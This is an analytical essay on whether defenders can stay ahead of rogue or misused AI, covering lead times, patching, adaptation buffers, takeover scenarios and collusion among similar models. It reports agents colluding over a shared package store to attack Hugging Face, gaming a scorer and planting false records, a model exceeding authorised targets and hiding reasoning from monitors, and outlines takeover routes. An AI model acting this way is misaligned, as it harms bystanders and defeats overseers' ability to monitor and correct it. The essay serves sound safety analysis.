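Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the world before any system can overpower it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also predicts that AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do, and will get better at this gradually. He thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

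Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps partly by analogy with the evolution of primates, though Christiano thinks he applies the analogy poorly. A jump would shorten the defenders' lead without warning. If an attacker's next system made in one step the progress that defenders had expected to take a year, the remedies they had planned for that year would come too late.

Measurements of hacking ability give each of them some support. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether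 they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tests were becoming too easy to settle the question. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A later version of the same model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, which shows that abilities can improve noticeably without a new product.

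Even smooth growth can end in a sudden loss. Suppose a rogue AI's ability is A, an attack on a power grid works only once its ability reaches B, and its ability doubles every D months. The attack becomes possible after

t = D × log₂(B/A)

months. If the AI has a quarter of the ability it needs and doubles it every five months, that is ten months away. Until then every attempt fails and the grid seems safe. Research in other fields, however impressive, doesn't postpone the date unless it raises B. If engineers make the grid four times as hard to attack, they gain another ten months. Christiano could therefore be right that AI will transform research before it can overpower anyone, and people could still lose suddenly because the research did little about the decisive weakness.

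Yudkowsky also doubts that gradual progress keeps defence ahead in practice. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not stopped laboratories from making pathogens more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences before the next disaster. The United States adopted a policy against some of that research in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. These examples show that defenders often fail to use the time they have, although there are exceptions, such as Anthropic giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

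### Why there is a lead at all

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a few developers reach each new capability first and others follow. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h is the amount of computation that money buys, and f_a is the performance that developers get from that amount of computation. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a.

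These improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). They also raise the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the *performance effect*). A dangerous capability therefore appears first in the largest investors' models. Smaller companies reach it later, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the largest investors have more capable models.

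In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. As a rough estimate, at that rate a developer with half the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level after about six months, and one with a tenth of the budget after about 21 months. The largest investors can extend their lead by spending more and keeping their methods secret, but they can lose it at once if they publish a model's weights or somebody steals them.

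Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their advantage for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The advantage also shrinks if models approach a ceiling beyond which better performance no longer helps. Followers then catch up, and the outcome depends mainly on whether the domain favours attack or defence, although the leaders may still be able to run more copies of their models.

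### How long the lead is now

Researchers usually estimate the lead by comparing *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. An attacker can run an open-weight model without the developer's monitoring and can often remove its safeguards.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress in AI with an index that combines the results of many tests. On this index, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI notes that the difference is about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

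AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as a closed model from November 2025. AISI concludes that open models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 could make almost twice as many attempts for the same money.

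*How far behind are open models?* reaches a different result. Across 17 sets of tests, it finds that open models are four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. It also finds that the gap has widened since January 2025, whereas AISI found that it narrowed. Both could be right, because AISI tested only hacking. The private tests may also exaggerate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose software can make the models perform slightly worse.

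The table subtracts the month and a half for finding and fixing a flaw in the two examples from each estimate of the lead.

| Basis of the estimate | Lead in months | Months left to install the fix |
|---|---|---|
| General index of ability | 4 | 2.5 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4–5 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Long simulated attacks | about 7 | about 5.5 |
| Public tests | 4–6 | 2.5–4.5 |
| Private tests | 8–10 | 6.5–8.5 |

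The browser passes on every estimate. The hospitals, which need six months, pass only if the private tests are right.

All of these estimates measure past gaps. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek R1 matched it on several tests about 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Nobody could have measured that gap until R1 appeared. Similarly, today's figures show how far behind open models were when they reached their current abilities, but not when they will match the best closed models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by British and American government institutes, the open model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. The lead may therefore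 be longer for the hardest attacks.

Defenders can keep their advantage in ability even when their lead in months shrinks. When the best open models lagged the best closed ones by six to ten months, and the length of tasks models could handle doubled every eight months, the closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. With a lag of four to seven months and doubling every 4.7 months, the ratio is about 1.8 to 2.8. On these figures, defenders with the best models have kept their advantage in skill but lost two or three months in which to use it. The lost time matters because hospitals, for example, don't update their machines faster when AI improves faster.

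### How long repairs take

The best figures on repair times suggest that many owners would miss a four-month deadline. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in devices that connect organisations to the internet, such as firewalls and remote-access systems. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, taking a median of 32 days. Even if every fix had been ready on the first day, at least 46% would still have been open when a four-month lead ended.

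Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders can fix it. VulnCheck reported that about 32% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 had been exploited by the day they became public. For those flaws, even an owner who installed a fix on the day of the announcement could have been too late, and defenders can prevent such attacks only by finding the flaws earlier. The figure covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most published flaws.

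Developers are much further from clearing the backlog from Anthropic's project by such a deadline. If they kept releasing about 9,300 fixes every six months, they would need nearly seven years to fix the remaining verified flaws. To finish within eight months, they would have to work about ten times as fast. These figures probably make their position look worse than it is, because fixes lag behind discoveries and developers can repair the most dangerous flaws first. Still, the pace is so far below what a lead of four to ten months requires that better estimates of the lead would hardly change the conclusion for software as a whole.

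Defenders can fix a few important systems much faster. Browser makers control their own updates, and a government can help power grid operators install a fix within weeks. Early-access programmes also give these defenders a longer lead by letting them start work before the model's public release.

### Adaptation buffers

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which AI systems people build, and who gets them, becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They propose more work on adaptation, meaning reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

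In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers cannot yet do it. She thinks it is unrealistic to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of attackers' hands indefinitely. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stockpiles, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

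Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping the newest models private. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation can begin before any model has it. In the hospital example, nobody can fix a particular flaw before finding it, but hospitals can disconnect old machines from the internet and practise working without them. If a forecast gave them four months' notice, they would have eight months for these general measures instead of four.

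Toner's proposals include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for economic recovery after a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. None of these requires AI, so work on them can begin now. But the buffer may still be too short. Researchers might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and defenders might face several new threats at once. If AI advances that quickly, Toner is pessimistic about people's chances.

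She also says that her argument covers people misusing AI, not a takeover by AI itself. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. This limit is important because an adaptation buffer depends on the attacker being behind the defenders.

### A rogue AI from a leading laboratory

The four to ten months that separate open models from closed ones would give no protection against a rogue AI that escaped from a leading laboratory, because it would be the newest model or a copy of it. Defenders outside the laboratory might not have access to an equal system yet. This follows from the reasoning of Pilz and colleagues, although they don't draw the conclusion. If the largest investors reach dangerous capabilities first, the first misaligned system with those capabilities will probably also be theirs.

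An AI can act outside its permitted limits while still in development, as Anthropic's research model did when it broke into a company's application.

Defenders could gain a lead over such a system only if they used the model for defence for some time before it escaped. A developer might, for instance, spend its first three months with a new model using it under close supervision to find and repair flaws, before giving it wider access. Three months would be enough for the browser but not for the hospitals. The developer would also be relying for defence on the model that might escape.

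### The exchange over "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a case in which the misaligned AI is in the lead. In one of its two endings, the fictional American company OpenBrain races against China and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. A misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed, kills most people within hours, and sends drones after the survivors.

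In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The scenario predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with such medicine would also have much better protection against disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

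He similarly argues that software developers with equally good bug-finders could remove flaws before release. He wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests, to protect them from manipulation. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a system slightly weaker than the persuader.

Buterin hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter a rogue AI from attacking, though he doesn't claim that people would win an all-out war against it. For this to work, the AI must not control all the police and armed forces, be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, or dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He accepts that many of the defences would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, and says that his case gets stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

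Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. As he reads the scenario, the leading companies merge with, buy or crush their competitors during 2028. Misaligned systems then develop nearly all the new technologies and can leave out the ones that would stop a takeover. Any remaining rivals have raced just as hard, so their AI is probably misaligned too.

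He also thinks a lead of six months would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making a system safe would set a company back by more than three months. A careful company that started two months behind and spent four more on safety would be six months behind.

Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine if an AI takeover requires years of building factories and other infrastructure. He also thought that an AI that failed to produce obvious defences might give itself away, because a company could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects and become suspicious if its AI had missed a great one. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the crucial ones, and that the company's staff would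 never agree on whether this was sabotage or just a different judgement.

Part of the disagreement is about how much advantage a six-month lead gives. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking, a system six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. If AI research sped up until ability doubled every month, it could handle tasks 64 times as long. In either case, a factory or a ventilation system might still take years to build. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if a rogue AI needs a lot of new machinery, and Kokotajlo's is strongest if it can win through persuasion, hacking or sabotage before it builds much.

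Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead, and wants AI technology to spread so that others can keep up. This conflicts with Toner's wish to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Wider access gives more defenders a system comparable to the leader's, which would help if the leader's AI went rogue, but it also lets criminals and terrorists catch up sooner. Giving capable models to many independent defenders before publishing them could partly achieve both aims, provided the models do not leak and the defenders act before everyone else catches up.

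## Whether the defending systems can be trusted

If many independent defenders receive early copies of a strong model, they also receive any flaw it has. If most systems share a hidden flaw, the defenders may be misaligned too, and people will already have given them access to the resources they were supposed to protect. The arguments about majorities, permission and lead time all rest on the assumption that benign and misaligned systems are separate groups, and that whatever one group takes, the other loses.

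### One flaw in many systems

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, gave the basic reasons for this worry in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one will run many copies. Rivals will imitate whatever worked. Hubinger therefore thought aligned and misaligned systems were unlikely to exist side by side. Nearly all would probably be aligned to about the same degree, or nearly all would be misaligned. He also expected such similar systems to cooperate easily.

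Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. Developers adjust a model until it performs well but don't choose its goals directly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the race has no benign side once AI reaches that level. Weaker systems might still do useful work first, such as repairing software.

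An example with invented numbers shows why similarity matters. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one system is misaligned but only a 0.03% chance that all five are, so a benign system is almost always available to help. If the five always fail together, the chance that any system is misaligned drops to 20%, but in that case all five are misaligned and no benign system is left, so pre-emption could not help against misaligned AI.

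Real developers are somewhere between these extremes. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, and the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded in July came from two developers' models. Similar failures at different companies suggest a common cause, such as training that rewards agents more reliably for finishing a task than for staying within the rules, but they don't show that the models have the same goals.

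If AI systems share a flaw, a single visible failure at least warns defenders about every similar system. Such a failure might come early. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a misaligned AI that expects its developer to shut it down may attempt a takeover despite a low chance of success, because waiting would mean certain defeat. If developers recognised the warning and acted on it, they could check similar systems before any of them became more dangerous.

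### Obstacles to collusion

Two misaligned systems may also be rivals. If their developers used different data and trained them for different behaviour, their goals may have little in common. Both would seek the same computers and money, and each might gain by exposing the other.

Recruiting allies is risky too, because a system that approaches the wrong partner gives its plan away. If each system it approaches has a 10% chance of telling a human, and each decides independently, a plan that needs 20 recruits has a 12% chance of staying secret (0.9^20). If the 20 are copies of one model and all react in the same way, that chance rises to 90%.

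In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people can prevent AI systems from colluding by giving each one a limited task, using systems with different training and knowledge, making them check one another's work, and restricting what they remember and whom they can contact. A system that only reviews software repairs, for example, would have little opportunity to collude.

Yudkowsky doubts that this would work against very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin*, he expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out, since people could not understand such systems well enough to take part in their agreements. Drexler's restrictions also make pre-emption harder. Defenders tracking a rogue AI across several companies need to share information quickly, and a channel that lets their systems do so could also carry unintended messages.

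### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents created such a channel in July 2026 and used it to organise their attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of how they behaved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

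OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages. One left a request for help there, others answered, and the agents came to use the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

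| Group of agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Launched in the test | Tens of thousands |
| Used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Already on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 |
| Joined the attack, out of those 533 | More than 90% |
| Refused outright to take part | One known case |
| Alerted a human | None found |

About 500 of the agents on the board did not join, but some had probably stopped running before the attack began. The 533 better show how agents reacted when they had the choice, and at most about 50 of them stayed out. METR did not study the agents that never used the board, so nobody knows how many would have joined.

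METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, although early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The agents had found a way to calculate the required data within hours, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated answers and passed. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system identified the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

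OpenAI likewise calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. None of this suggests that their goal was to escape or take power. They still did serious damage, running their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloading four private code repositories. A system can therefore endanger bystanders even when its goal is as narrow as passing a test.

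The attack is strong evidence that copies of a model can fail together. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood very short messages from one another immediately, perhaps because they were copies working on similar tasks. Two of them separately invented the same system of personal mailboxes, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained the research agents while agents were already using an earlier message board, so they may have learned the habit in training. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the causes.

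It also weakens the hope that good copies will police bad ones. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent, which had supplied the stolen credentials for the attack, forbade this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. The agents could restrain one another, but the standards they enforced allowed them to break into another company.

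The circumstances limit how far these findings apply to defending systems. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. OpenAI later tested its safeguards against the incident and said it believed they would have prevented it. The agents also cooperated clumsily. Some crashed their own runs, and one impersonated another by mistake, after which the agents began signing messages cryptographically. Both models were OpenAI's, so the attack did not test whether models from different developers would cooperate.

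### Missed warnings and a compromised investigator

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI received the kind of early warning that similarity makes valuable, but missed several signs or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led investigators to an improvised board in the same hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised package store offline on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise the board's significance, and testing resumed two days later. The company noticed suspicious activity from the new run only on 19 July, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

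Afterwards, METR's investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, because most were far too long for people to read in the time available. The analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. About 7% of the records contained false entries that the agents had planted to test a way of disguising their actions.

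Hugging Face used a different developer's model to investigate the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AI providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. A model from another developer is less likely to share the attacker's flaws or sympathies, which gives defenders good reason to keep several kinds available, even if some are less capable. Open-weight models are also useful because a provider cannot withhold them in an emergency, although attackers can use them too.

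### GPT-6 Astra outside its authorised targets

Newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra carried out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, tampering with software that other people would later install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In simulations where it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access, Astra took malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks, up to 12% of the time.

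Every copy of a model has the tendencies that such a test measures. If a defending system took a malicious action in 12% of its jobs, the chance of it completing ten jobs without one would be only 28% (0.88^10). Instructions for real work will often be clearer than in those simulations, so these figures probably overstate the danger. The result also comes from single runs, so unlike the events at Hugging Face, it isn't evidence that copies would coordinate. Nor does it show whether another developer's model has the same tendency.

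OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Another OpenAI test ranked the two models the other way round. Both results may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. An operator should therefore be wary of trusting a defending system because it did well in one test, especially if its real work will differ from that test.

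Tests also become weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. Transformer, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that Astra is remarkably aware of evaluations, much harder to monitor than earlier models, and able to manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Being able to hide information does not mean that Astra does so, but it makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

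Some results are more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, which is close to the job a defending system would do. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. The models that broke the rules elsewhere were mostly trying too hard to complete a task, and developers can probably correct that more easily than a model secretly working against its operators. Until they do, a system told to stop rogue AI by any means may harm people in the attempt.

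### The risks of occupying everything

Pre-emption increases the damage that a misaligned defender can do. Barten and Martin describe a slow route to takeover in which an AI hides its goals while becoming deeply integrated into the economy, and perhaps the government and armed forces. People come to depend on it, and it gains control of factories and other resources before it attacks. A programme to fill every job and server with supposedly benign AI would complete most of these steps for a misaligned defender. Such a defender may already have the passwords to a power grid that another rogue AI would have to break into.

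Haste adds to the danger, because a developer that wants its systems in place before a rogue AI arrives has to release its best model early, with less time to look for flaws. The income from the work those systems do can then pay for a more capable model, and rivals will hurry to keep up. Pre-emption might therefore speed up the arrival of the dangerous systems it is meant to guard against. It is unclear by how much, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to move quickly.

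Pre-empting these resources could also give a few companies or governments a great deal of power, even if their AI systems obey them perfectly. A benign AI does what its legitimate operators intend, and they may intend to dominate everyone else. Spreading the work among many operators would reduce this risk, though less if they all rent the same model from one developer, who can change or withdraw it.

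A simple calculation shows when the protection is worth these risks. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of disaster is 20% without pre-emption. With it, the chance is 5% if the defenders are benign and 40% if they are not. If q is the probability that they are not benign, the overall chance of disaster with pre-emption is

0.05(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.05 + 0.35q

This is below 20% only while q is below 0.15/0.35, which is 3/7, or about 43%.

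The limit on q changes a lot with the assumptions. If misaligned defenders would raise the chance of disaster to 80%, because they control the power grid and most of the world's computers, q has to be below 20%. If instead disaster is only 10% likely without pre-emption and the other numbers keep their original values, q has to be below 1/7, or about 14%.

The calculation also uses the same 20% whether or not the defenders are benign, which is probably wrong. If a flaw is widespread, the flawed systems will exist with or without pre-emption. Suppose the chance of disaster without pre-emption is 15% if the systems are benign and 30% if they are not. Pre-emption then lowers the risk by ten percentage points if they are benign and raises it by ten if they are not, so it helps as long as q is below 50%. The risk to count against pre-emption is therefore the extra harm the systems could do with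 the access it gives them.

### Defences that people can check

Some defences require little trust in the AI that helps produce them. Barten and Martin sort safety measures by whether they need no AI, AI too weak to take over, or AI strong enough to take over. They say the last group is usable only if the AI is reliably aligned. Respirators and lamps that clean the air can work without any AI. If an AI designs a better lamp, engineers can measure its light and test whether it kills microbes, whatever the AI's goals were.

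Mathematical proofs about software offer similar protection, but ordinary repairs are harder to judge. Tests can show that a repair stops a known attack, but a misaligned AI could hide a new flaw in the same code. Reviewers can reduce this risk by insisting on small changes, using another developer's model to look for hidden flaws, and installing the repair themselves so that the AI never gets access to the machine. These steps take time, and reviewers already have a long backlog.

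Occupying and matching usually need more trust. An AI that holds a job or a server has continuing access, so approving its work on the first day does not guarantee that it will behave well on the next. An AI that pursues intruders at machine speed may act before any person can judge whether it is right. Operators can have other AI systems monitor it, but a monitor built from the same model may miss or excuse the behaviour it should report. AISI warned in November 2026 that evaluations of monitors can also be misleading because of how testers choose their simulated attacks.

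Limiting AI to work that people can check gives up some protection to reduce the added risk if the systems are misaligned. Suppose this restricted programme lowers the chance of disaster to 12% if the systems are benign and raises it to only 21% if they are not. The table compares it with the unrestricted programme from the earlier example.

| Chance that the defenders are not benign | No pre-emption | Every kind of pre-emption | Only work that people can check |
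|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| 25% | 20% | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 19.0% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 26.0% | 17.4% |

With these numbers, the restricted programme is better once the chance that the defenders are misaligned exceeds about 27%, and it stays better than doing nothing up to about 89%. People who disagree about whether current AI is trustworthy could therefore agree on much of the work, such as proofs, reviewed repairs and physical protection against disease.

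An operator could also let a defending AI act quickly within limits, such as suspending a suspicious program for ten minutes, but require a person to approve anything permanent. A misaligned defender could still suspend the wrong programs or ignore an accomplice, but it could not quietly take over the machines. But if a rogue AI copies itself within minutes, a person may have to approve thousands of decisions an hour, and operators would be under pressure to remove the requirement just when a mistake would do the most damage.
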